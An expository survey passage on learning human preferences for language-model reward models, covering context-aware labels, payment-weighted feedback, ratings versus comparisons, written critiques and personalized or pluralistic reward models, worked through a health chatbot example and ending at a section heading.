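An annotator who compares two answers to a medical question may have to guess whether the person asking is a doctor. Different guesses lead to different labels, but the labels don't record the guesses. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into choosing a context, such as "the user is a doctor", and judging the answers given that context.

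Let D(c) be the true difference in score between two answers in the right context c, and M(c) the difference that the model predicts for that context. If the model picks context k instead, its error is limited by

|D(c) − M(k)| ≤ |D(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(k)|.

Suppose someone types "ibuprofen child" into the health chatbot to find out the dose, so the detailed answer should score 1.39 higher than the brief one. A model told that the question is about a dose scores the detailed answer 1 higher, an error of 0.39 in judging the answers. If it treats the question as ordinary, it scores the brief answer 1.39 higher, so choosing the wrong context adds an error of 2.39. When a model judges answers well within a stated context, the developer may gain more by paying people to label contexts than by buying more comparisons.

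Pitis and colleagues built a dataset to test how well models judge within a context. Every context in it has a counterpart that reverses the preference. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is better if it is the effect on the food industry. A model that ignores the context gets half of these cases right. Some contexts state a criterion, while others describe a scenario that only implies it. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people agreed with its labels in 97 of 100 cases with criteria and 95 of 100 with scenarios.

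The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model further on about 34,000 examples from this dataset and an ordinary one. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset that it hadn't trained on:

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model, no context | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Original reward model, with context | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
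| Context-aware reward model, with context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with context | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is the most convincing, because the other test questions came from the same generator as the training data. The original model did much better with criteria than with scenarios. This may help explain the low scores on *RMGAP*, since Zhou and Li told a language model to write prompts that imply a style without naming it.

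Models sometimes ignored the context completely. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to comparisons from Arena that the response should be nonsense and its rating random. A model that followed this would agree with the users' votes 50% of the time, but the original reward model agreed 66.7% of the time. With another instruction, to give bad examples and rate worse responses higher, the original model agreed with the votes 64.8% of the time and the context-aware model 51.8%. Even the context-aware model didn't fully reverse its preferences. It agreed with 77% of the votes without added context, so a full reversal would have lowered agreement to about 23%.

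Real conversations seldom come with a stated context, so one has to be supplied. When GPT-4 guessed a context from an Arena prompt and its two answers, the context-aware model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the user had preferred, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A context written with that knowledge can reveal the preferred answer, so 90.9% is not a realistic expectation in practice. Still, the difference suggests that choosing the right context is now harder than using it.

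One description of a user can provide context for many questions. The researchers wrote five artificial user profiles and had GPT-4 label the test questions as each user would. GPT-4 then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few labelled comparisons. The context-aware model's average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile reconstructed from two comparisons, 76.2% with one reconstructed from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. For the two users who disagreed with most of the model's default choices, two comparisons raised accuracy from about 34% to 53%. This is encouraging for minority preferences when data is scarce, but real people are less consistent than a language model following a written profile.

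With a long profile, the model also has to find the relevant part. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined answers from the World Values Survey with style preferences to create 288 artificial users. Each full profile had about 200 statements about values and four about style. With the full profile, the best of six models chose the right response about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no profile. With only the relevant statements, its accuracy was above 99%. That figure is partly a result of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations that a strong model judged perfectly when given the relevant statements. But the drop to 75% shows how much the rest of a profile can reduce accuracy. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different responses, the models tended to follow style. All six models predate the current generation, which may do better.

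A model can be accurate without using a user's profile, because its default choice may happen to suit that user. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a direct check for models that receive examples of a user's past choices. The check reverses the recorded choices, leaves the prompts and responses unchanged, and counts how often the model's prediction also reverses.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

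Knowing the context doesn't tell a developer how much a preference matters. Suppose one version of the health chatbot corrects a dangerous dose, while another fixes spelling mistakes in two other answers. The second version wins more comparisons, but the first is clearly better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always find the best version from choices alone. Two developers could agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about which questions matter most. Their labels would be identical, so an algorithm would pick the same version for both and be wrong for one of them.

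Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. No money changed hands. The annotators reported informally that each judgment took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, to put them on a similar scale. They then trained policies directly on the amounts, using the loss

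loss = (difference in reward − payment)².

This loss can keep a rare exception from being averaged away. Suppose 1% of the health chatbot's comparisons concern doses, and people would pay one unit for a brief answer to an ordinary question. If they would also pay one unit for a detailed answer about a dose, a model that ignores the exception has an average loss of 0.04. If they would pay ten units for the detailed answer, the average loss is 1.2, about 30 times as much. A penalty on large weights is then much less likely to prevent the model from learning the exception.

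On new pairs, the policy that learned from payments predicted the amounts with 56% lower squared error than one that learned only from choices. Some of this advantage was inevitable, since only one of the two had trained on amounts. The other measures are more informative:

| Preferred response chosen | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
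| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on payments barely changed how many choices the policy got right overall, but the policy got more of the important ones right and did worse on style. Both policies were close to guessing overall, so the evidence is modest. In a simpler test, training could only blend two models that differed on three prompts, and annotators said directly which model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices.

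Payments could also help a minority with strong preferences. In the earlier example, where 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, payments that matched people's values would favour B by 0.34 on average, which is the difference in average utility. However, dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation hides that some people care more about everything. Without that step, richer people might count for more because they can afford to pay more. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the issue by trying to learn the preferences of a single developer rather than a population.

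### When grades make a ranking worse

An easier way to record the strength of a preference is to keep grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", which developers often discard before training. However, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding these grades can produce a more accurate ranking.

Their result applies to a simple counting method, which adds up each item's points over all its comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Whichever they choose, they are equally likely to call it slightly better, worth one point, or much better, worth three. A developer who adds up the points needs about 26% more comparisons than one who counts votes to be equally sure of ranking A first, because the grades only add random variation to the totals.

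This follows from Xu and colleagues' modeling assumption that a larger gap in quality makes people more likely to choose the better item, but no more likely to call it much better. The grade is therefore pure noise, and a statistical method that accounted for this would ignore it. Discarding grades also helps only once there are enough comparisons. With very few, votes often tie, and even noisy grades can break the tie.

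Real grades probably carry some information, since people in the small study of repeated comparisons stuck to their "much better" choices more often than to their "slightly better" ones. But Xu and colleagues found that ignoring grades also worked better on real film ratings. For pairs of popular films, they either added up the differences between users' ratings or counted the users who preferred each film. The counts predicted other users' preferences more accurately.

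That test measured only which film people preferred, and Whitfill and Slocum also got almost no improvement from payments on the direction of preference. Their gains came from knowing which improvements mattered most. Xu and colleagues also assume that each item has one true score shared by everyone, so their model contains no minority with unusually strong preferences. In the 60–40 example, counting votes finds the majority's favourite, while adding up strengths finds the option with the higher average utility. A developer who wants the majority's favourite may therefore be right to discard the grades, but one who is worried about rare, serious errors would lose information they need.

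### Ratings and personal thresholds

Unlike a comparison, ratings of individual answers can record that neither is acceptable, for instance because both give a dangerous dose.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method for learning from such ratings, and tests it on simulated robots. An earlier method fixed boundaries between the rating levels and pushed the scores of all behaviours with the same rating towards one value. R4 instead takes one recorded behaviour from each rating level and ranks them by the reward model's predicted scores. Training reduces the squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. Behaviours with the same rating can still have different scores.

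Eight people rated 100 recordings for each task they took part in, using between 4 and 12 rating levels, a number they chose themselves. Robots learned significantly faster with rewards from R4 than with those from the earlier rating method, and participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The human study didn't include comparisons, but in simulations, learning was significantly faster with R4 than with all its rivals, including three methods based on comparisons, in three of six tasks. Each comparison showed two recordings, so those methods received judgments on twice as many recordings for the same number of labels. However, the simulated ratings contained no mistakes.

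*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. In its model, everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each person has a private threshold for giving a good rating. A rater gives two items different ratings only if the rater's threshold lies between the items' scores. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51 and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one rater in a hundred will rate them differently, although anyone could tell them apart in a direct comparison.

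A nearly perfect ranking of n items therefore requires a number of raters proportional to n², whereas sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n log n judgments. For 50 answers and evenly spread thresholds, 2,500 raters would leave a total uncertainty of about two places across the whole ranking, while sorting the answers would take roughly 280 comparisons. A five-point scale gives each person four thresholds instead of one, which reduces the number of raters to about 625. For a rough ranking, a number of raters proportional to n can be enough to place each item within a few positions of its true rank.

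R4 succeeded with far fewer people because it had an easier task. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to reconcile one person's "good" with another's. Their robots also needed only a useful reward rather than an exact ranking of all the recordings. In addition, a neural network can apply what it learns from one recording to similar ones, whereas Villemaud and colleagues treat every item as unrelated to the others.

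The threshold problem would be more serious for a developer who collected a few ratings from each of many people. If strict raters happened to judge most of the dose answers, a reward model trained on their ratings could score those answers too low. Comparisons remove this effect because the same annotator judges both answers.

### Asking which features matter

When someone chooses between two answers, the choice doesn't show which of their many differences mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied two ways to find out. In the first, people give a separate preference for each feature, such as the colour or size of a mushroom. In the second, people describe what mattered, and the method treats anything they leave out as irrelevant.

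That assumption lets the method create extra training data without collecting more human feedback. Suppose a person prefers a small green mushroom to a large red one and mentions only the colour. The method adds a second example in which a large green mushroom beats a small red one. With six features, one explanation can produce many such examples.

In simulations, combining both kinds of information produced accurate reward models from fewer comparisons. The gain was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. The method also beat ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 had to work out the relevant features from people's own descriptions.

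The added work for annotators is less clear. Peng and colleagues divided 36 people equally among ordinary comparisons, comparisons with questions about each feature, and comparisons with both those questions and a written description. The feature questions took significantly longer than ordinary comparisons, but the version with descriptions didn't, even though it required more. With 12 people per group, chance could easily explain this result. The participants also applied scoring rules from the researchers, so they knew exactly which features mattered, while people judging by their own tastes may not know this.

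The reward models in these experiments were weighted sums of features, which can't represent a conditional preference unless the condition is itself a feature. If an annotator explains a choice about a dose by saying "it was more detailed", such a model gives more weight to detail on every question. The explanation "it was more detailed, and this is about a dose" would be far more useful because it identifies the relevant context. In the earlier description-length calculation, finding that context accounted for most of the comparisons needed.

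### Written reasons as a training signal

Generative reward models already write reasons before their verdicts, but training usually rewards only the verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often reach the right one for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two accounts of the French Revolution. The model correctly preferred the first, but its explanation cited that account's structure and described both as factually correct. The human annotator had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

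The researchers found that 20–30% of correct verdicts from several leading models came with flawed critiques. They identified flaws by comparing each critique with a human one, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have made valid points that the annotator didn't mention. Still, the human critiques contained information that a language model struggled to supply. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time when asked directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the main points of a human one.

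Wang and colleagues used this comparison in training. The model received a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and up to 1 more if the critique accompanying a correct verdict matched the human's main points. After about 70 training steps, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters began to outperform versions trained on verdicts alone, and they stayed ahead. The test measured overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether the models also learned more exceptions.

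Good critiques are expensive, and few preference datasets include them. The researchers therefore trained another model on a limited set of human critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for comparisons that had no critiques. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. A language model can also write the reasons. In *RationalRewards* (2026), a study of image generation, about 72% of the generated reasons passed a consistency check.

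The reasons people give aren't always reliable either. In the experiment where researchers secretly swapped people's recorded choices, some participants justified the response they had rejected. A model trained to match such explanations would learn reasons that played no part in the original choice. Developers could reduce this risk by asking people for their reasons as they choose, and checking whether they give the same reasons when they see the pair again.

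## Experiments with models of how people differ

A developer who can't get richer labels from every user can still learn about one user from the others. This requires a structured prior, which is a model's built-in assumption about how preferences vary across people or contexts. With different priors, a model can make opposite predictions from the same few choices.

### One user, two priors

Suppose a user of the health chatbot has made four comparisons and picked the brief answer once. A model fitted only to those choices would predict "brief" 25% of the time, but four choices are weak evidence. People in general choose the brief answer about 75% of the time, and a prior lets the model combine that rate with the user's own choices.

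One common prior assumes that people's rates of choosing "brief" cluster around a single value. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 2 works as if every user had already made eight imaginary choices, six of them brief. After the four real choices, one of them brief, the prediction is (6 + 1) / (8 + 4), or 58%, so the chatbot would keep giving this user brief answers.

Another prior assumes two camps: 80% of people choose the brief answer nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose it once in ten. The overall average is 74%, almost the same as before. Someone in the majority camp would make this user's four choices with probability 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009. For someone in the minority camp, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.0729. Allowing for the sizes of the camps, the chance that this user belongs to the minority is

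(0.2 × 0.0729) / (0.2 × 0.0729 + 0.8 × 0.0009) = 95%.

The predicted chance of "brief" falls to about 14%, and the chatbot would switch to detailed answers.

The two-camp prior predicts poorly for people between the two camps. If someone picks "brief" in 10 of 20 comparisons, it gives a 74% chance that they will pick it next time. If they pick it in 9 of 20, it gives 14%. The beta prior gives sensible predictions of 57% and 54%. Which prior is better depends on the population, and a developer can check only by grouping the choices by person, because both populations split about 75 to 25 when the votes are pooled anonymously.

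Both priors fail for a user whose preference depends on the question. Suppose a carer prefers brief answers to ordinary questions and detailed answers to questions about doses, each nine times in ten. Three of the four comparisons were about doses, and the carer chose "detailed" every time. The fourth was an ordinary question, and the carer chose "brief". Neither prior takes account of the question, so each predicts the same chance of choosing "brief" for every question, 58% with one prior and 14% with the other. The correct figures are 90% for ordinary questions and 10% for questions about doses.

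To fix this, the developer has to define the camps by their pattern across contexts. Suppose 80% of people share the carer's pattern and 20% want detail everywhere. The three dose comparisons then don't help identify the carer's camp, because people in both camps would make the same choices. The single ordinary comparison raises the probability of the carer's pattern to 97%, and the model predicts "brief" 88% of the time on ordinary questions and 10% of the time on dose questions. But the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of contexts. With ten contexts and two possible tastes in each, there are 1,024 patterns, and most would have hardly any people in the data, so practical methods have to assume that a few patterns explain most of the differences between people.

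### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning doesn't try to find out who wants what. It predicts how much opinions of each output vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed it alongside their Borda count theorem, tested two versions. One gives each output an average score μ and a spread σ, and assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve. Then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

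where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread is 3, it wins only 63% of the time. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps with a gap between them.

The researchers tested both on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They mixed the halves without labeling which half each comparison came from. They then counted how often the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into responding harmfully.

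| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
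| Several possible scores, cautious | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, and both versions scored the harmful response higher slightly more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which ranks each output by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. In the example above, that value is about −6 for the controversial output A and −1.2 for B, so B now ranks higher. The rule makes sense when people disagree about harm, but for matters of taste it would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love.

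Developers can also use the method to spot datasets that mix different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the outputs rather than from hidden context. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture of the two.

But a wide spread doesn't show why people disagree, and careless clicks can widen it too. The formula also draws the scores of A and B independently, as if one person had judged A and another B. So it can't represent a group of people who rate both outputs highly but all agree that A is better.

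### Mixtures of reward models

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, trained several reward models together with a router, a small network that gives each model a weight depending on the prompt. The predicted chance that A beats B is the weighted average of the models' separate Bradley–Terry predictions.

They prove that if a population contains groups with different win rates, a single Bradley–Terry model must have a higher loss than a model that knows which group each label came from. The minimum extra loss is proportional to the variance between the groups' win rates. For the two camps in the health chatbot example, the minimum is 0.13 nats per comparison, and the actual extra loss is 0.25. But a mixture can't recover this loss from the prompt alone. If both camps ask the same questions, the best prediction for an unidentified user is still 74%.

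MiCRo therefore needs a clue about what the user wants, which it gets from a stated criterion such as scientific rigour. The researchers retrained the router on 50 comparisons per criterion, with the criterion added to the prompt. For each comparison, they multiplied each reward model's weight by

e^(−loss / τ),

where τ controls how fast the weights change, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Reward models that predicted the choice well gained weight, and the router learned to reproduce the new weights.

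On the dataset of reversed preferences that Pitis and colleagues built, a single reward model was 65.9% accurate. A mixture that used the same fixed weights for every prompt reached 78.4%, and MiCRo with its retrained router reached 82.2%. On scientific rigour, the single model scored 33%, which is worse than guessing, and MiCRo scored 81%. However, accuracy on storytelling fell from 84% to 75%.

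The large average gain also depended on the training data. The researchers had turned each rating criterion into a separate preference and dropped the pairs on which all the criteria agreed, so the labels often conflicted. When they trained on a large general collection of comparisons instead, the single model scored 80.0% and MiCRo 81.1%. The experiment shows that a mixture can separate conflicting criteria, but not that it can separate the preferences of different people.

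*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar mixture for simulated robots, with labels from 100 crowdworkers on some of the tasks. The mixture had the best average result in each of three groups of tasks, though not the best result on every task. Its weights depend only on the robot's recorded movements, so it makes the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about a pair.

### A few shared reward functions

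Low-rank models, such as LoRe, use the labels' authorship directly. They assume that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few functions:

reward for person n = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_K × r_K.

Training fits the shared functions r to everyone's comparisons and each person's weights w to that person's own. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that a new user then requires only K new numbers, which a closely related method, PReF, could infer from as few as ten comparisons.

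Unlike the two-camp prior, this structure can represent people whose preferences fall between the two camps. Suppose one shared function gives the brief answer odds of 9 to 1 over the detailed answer, and another gives the reverse. A person with weights of 0.25 on the first and 0.75 on the second would choose the brief answer 25% of the time. With a third function that rewarded detail only on dose questions, the structure could also represent the carer.

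But the model would have such a function only if it had learned one during training. If few people in the original data cared about detail on dose questions, the K functions would probably represent more common differences, and no choice of weights could then produce that preference. A larger K might help, but it would mean estimating more numbers for each user.

LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. If every shared function rewards politeness, no allowed weighting can describe a user who dislikes it. Freedman removed this restriction so people could put negative weight on something others value. Freedman's experiments used simulated annotators, so they don't show how well real minorities fit such a model.

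### Learning where to start

When a user has given only a few comparisons, the learned weights depend heavily on the weights that training starts from. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Meta Reward Modeling, a way to learn good starting weights. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum of shared functions, here only two. During training, the method adjusts the weights by one small step to fit a tenth of a user's comparisons. It tests the adjusted weights on the user's other comparisons, then changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the adjusted weights would have done better on the test. After the method has repeated this for many users, one step from the starting weights should be enough to fit a new user reasonably well.

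This resembles the prior with one central value, because everyone starts at the same point and moves a short way from it. To keep training from concentrating on typical users, Cai and colleagues give more influence to users whose choices the model predicts badly. They multiply each user's test loss by

σ( (loss − threshold) / 0.5 ).

A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 73%, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 27%.

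They compared the method with five other personalized models, including LoRe, PAL and VPL. PAL describes each user as a blend of a few typical preferences, while VPL compresses a user's past comparisons into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as extra input. The table shows accuracy for users who weren't in the training data. The Reddit dataset contains comparisons of summaries, and the table's Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

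| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons | Reddit, 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer base model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

On PRISM, where each person gave few comparisons, PAL, VPL and LoRe all did worse than a shared model that treated everyone alike. Meta Reward Modeling did better than the shared model, but by only 0.7 points when it used the same base model. On Reddit, where new users gave 50 comparisons each, LoRe also beat the shared model.

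Cai and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from each new user. Every method in this test improved with more comparisons, and Meta Reward Modeling stayed ahead throughout. VPL made better use of a few comparisons than LoRe, which needed more to improve noticeably. Using more than two shared functions brought no clear benefit. People may still differ in more than two ways, since a rare difference might be impossible to detect with so little data.

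For the tenth of PRISM users it served worst, the method was right only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but much of this may be bad luck. Half of each person's data was used for testing, or about nine comparisons for a typical PRISM participant. If a model were right 65% of the time for every user, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37% on a test of that length. The figure for the worst-served half, 53.2%, is also close to what luck would produce. These results therefore don't show whether the model reverses any particular person's preferences.

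Giving extra weight to badly predicted users raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Focusing the weighting further, by treating only the worst tenth of each batch as hard to learn, gave lower accuracy both overall and for the worst-served users. This may be because the weighting doesn't distinguish users with unusual tastes from users who click carelessly, and both can be hard to predict.

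### Sets of reward models that match the vote

A developer who has no record of who gave each label can still try to preserve the split in opinion. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a set of reward models so that the share scoring A above B matches the share of annotators who prefer A. For the health chatbot's ordinary questions, four reward models might score the brief answer higher and one the detailed answer. The developer would train a separate policy with each reward model, and could then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request.

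A small set of reward models can be enough to approximate how a population's preferences are split. If we could draw k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences exactly into a reward model, the share of models that prefer A would differ from the population's share by an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would therefore be no more than 10 percentage points, however many people there were. Such a set is hard to find because nobody knows the annotators' complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known exactly.

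Their practical method builds the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. The method readjusts the models' weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward model that gives a fixed verdict on each pair. The gains levelled off at about six models.

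This comparison is lenient, since a fixed verdict on an 80–20 pair is off by 20 points, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 80% exactly. The case for a set of models is stronger once policy training starts, because even an accurate single score can lead to the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described.

Some of the reward models in a set may represent extreme views, and Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers without losing too much calibration. This guarantee still allows a developer to remove an entire minority's views. Suppose 80% of people always want brief answers and 20% always want detailed ones. A reward model that always favors brief answers disagrees with 20% of people's choices, and one that always favors detailed answers disagrees with 80%. If an outlier is any model that disagrees more than three times as often as the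 best possible one, the model that favors detailed answers is an outlier. Without it, the set predicts that everyone wants brief answers, which is off by 20 points and well within the theorem's limit of 50.

The method doesn't need to know which annotator gave which label, but it needs several labels for each pair. The three human-annotated datasets averaged between 3.5 and 7.6 labels per pair. With four annotators and a true split of 80 to 20, the observed share is typically off by 20 percentage points, so the method trains on a noisy target. The resulting reward models may not correspond to real people, because many different populations would produce the same votes.

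### Swapping one user's parameters for another's

A personalized model can be accurate without having learned anything about individual users. In September 2026, Ma, Zhang and Zhao checked for this in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* by comparing PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe at the same size, about 2.8 million parameters each. They fitted each user's parameters to labelled pairs from up to eight earlier interactions. A language model then wrote 64 explanations of why a user might like a product or place, and each method picked one. They measured how much the chosen text overlapped with what the user had written, on a scale from 0 to 1.

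| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Ranking model with no labelled pairs from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

The researchers designed the model in the last row, which takes a written profile of the user as input. It did as well as VPL and better than the other three. The researchers then replaced each user's fitted parameters with another user's, and the overlap changed by at most 0.0008, so the personal parameters had contributed practically nothing.

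Ma and colleagues explain that the language model had read the user's profile before it wrote the 64 candidates, so most of the personalization had already happened. The labels also came from overlap between texts rather than people's choices. The result therefore doesn't show that personal parameters are useless for a preference such as brevity, especially when the candidates haven't been adapted to the user.

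Swapping parameters between users is still an easy test that any developer could run. If accuracy stays the same after the swap, the model isn't using what it learned about individuals. On PRISM, this test would show whether the small gain from Meta Reward Modeling comes from personalization or from a better model of people in general.

### Giving less weight to unusual labels

Some methods model groups instead of individuals, so each model has more labels to train on. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (June 2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues adapted reward models to seven countries in PRISM, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. For each country, they took a global reward model trained on broad preference data and trained it further on that country's comparisons.

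Their method has two steps. It first discards comparisons that the global model already predicts correctly, so that training concentrates on what is distinctive about the country. It then weights each remaining comparison by

weight = e^(global score of the chosen answer − global score of the rejected answer),

with a maximum of 1. If the global model gave the chosen answer a 20% chance of winning, the label gets a weight of 0.25. If it gave a 5% chance, the weight is 0.05.

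The researchers measured accuracy on all of a country's test comparisons and on those where its annotators disagreed with the global model. These are the averages over the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models:

| Training | All comparisons | Comparisons where the country disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Global model only | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| All labels, equal weight | 62.1% | 27.4% |
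| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Discarding only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Both steps | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Both steps, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With both steps, the model predicted many more of the disagreements than it did with ordinary training, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Tuning for overall accuracy removed most of that advantage. With a larger reward model of 8 billion parameters, both steps together did worse than ordinary training (61.4% compared with 62.9%).

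Oh and colleagues argue that a label which contradicts a strong global consensus is more likely to be a mistake. This is reasonable if mistakes are common and real differences are usually small. They also want to keep extreme preferences from dominating a country's model. But the weight they give a label depends only on how far it departs from the global model, so the method reduces the influence of a firmly held disagreement as much as it does a careless click.

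The effect can outweigh a country's majority. Suppose the global model gives answer A a 95% chance of beating B, but 60% of a country's annotators choose B. With weighting alone, each vote for B counts for 0.05 and each vote for A counts for 1. Votes for B then make up only 7% of the weighted total, so the country's model would learn that A is much better. More than 95% of the annotators would have to choose B to reverse the global preference. An ordinary prior loses influence as data accumulates, but this weighting would have the same effect regardless of the number of labels.

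Discarding the agreeing labels creates the opposite problem. If 95% of a country's annotators choose A and 5% choose B, perhaps by mistake, only the votes for B remain. This probably explains why discarding alone did so badly overall. Using both steps balances the two errors, but the result depends on how long and how fast the model trains, because low weights slow down learning without adding any evidence for A.

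Cai and colleagues do nearly the opposite and give more weight to users whom the model predicts badly. Their method may learn from careless annotators, while Oh and colleagues' weighting may ignore sincere ones. Asking people to make some of their unusual choices a second time would reduce both risks, because the labels they confirm could keep their full weight.

### What the methods need and whom they miss

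| Method | What training requires | What a new user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Anonymous comparisons | Nothing, but the scores are the same for everyone |
| MiCRo | Anonymous comparisons, plus some with a stated context | A stated context |
| LoRe and PReF | A record of who made each comparison | About ten comparisons, in PReF's case |
| Meta Reward Modeling | A record of who made each comparison | A few comparisons |
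| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several labels per pair | A choice between policies |
| The method for countries | Each annotator's country | Their country |

Many existing datasets don't meet these requirements. Developers can't reconstruct the vote shares if they kept only majority verdicts, or learn how each annotator's choices relate to one another if they deleted annotators' identities. Keeping a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator takes little effort during data collection, but it creates a record of people's tastes and values that the developer has to protect.

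People who give little feedback are often missing from the tests too. Cai and colleagues removed PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and Reddit annotators with fewer than 50 labels, which left only 40 people in the Reddit data. Oh and colleagues left out countries with too few participants. They also treated each country as one group, which they acknowledge can hide minorities within it. All their training data is in English.

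All of the personal models give a user with no history the majority's answer. In the health chatbot example, one well-chosen comparison would help a lot, because choosing the detailed answer once raises the probability that the user belongs to the minority from 20% to 69%. But this works only if the model already represents the minority. Cai and colleagues trained on about 640 PRISM users at a time. A taste shared by 1% of people would appear in about six of them, who would supply roughly 60 training comparisons on all subjects combined. If the taste concerned only medicine doses, those 60 might include no relevant comparisons.

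## Experiments that borrow knowledge from language models

A reward model trained without comparisons about medicine doses can still start from a language model that has learned a great deal about medicine from ordinary text. This might help it recognize a dose question and guess what people want from the answer, which the scarce labels don't teach it. A developer can check the recognition by reading a few questions, but checking the guess requires asking people what they want.

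Recognition alone greatly reduces the data needed, because the reward model no longer has to find the relevant context among thousands of others. Suppose the health chatbot's developer considers adding a written rule, "prefer detailed answers to questions about doses". The developer then needs labels only to check whether the rule is right. If people prefer the detailed answer to dose questions 80% of the time, there is a 97% chance that they will choose it in at least six of ten comparisons. If they prefer it only 20% of the time, as on other questions, the chance is less than 1%.

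### Writing out a user's criteria

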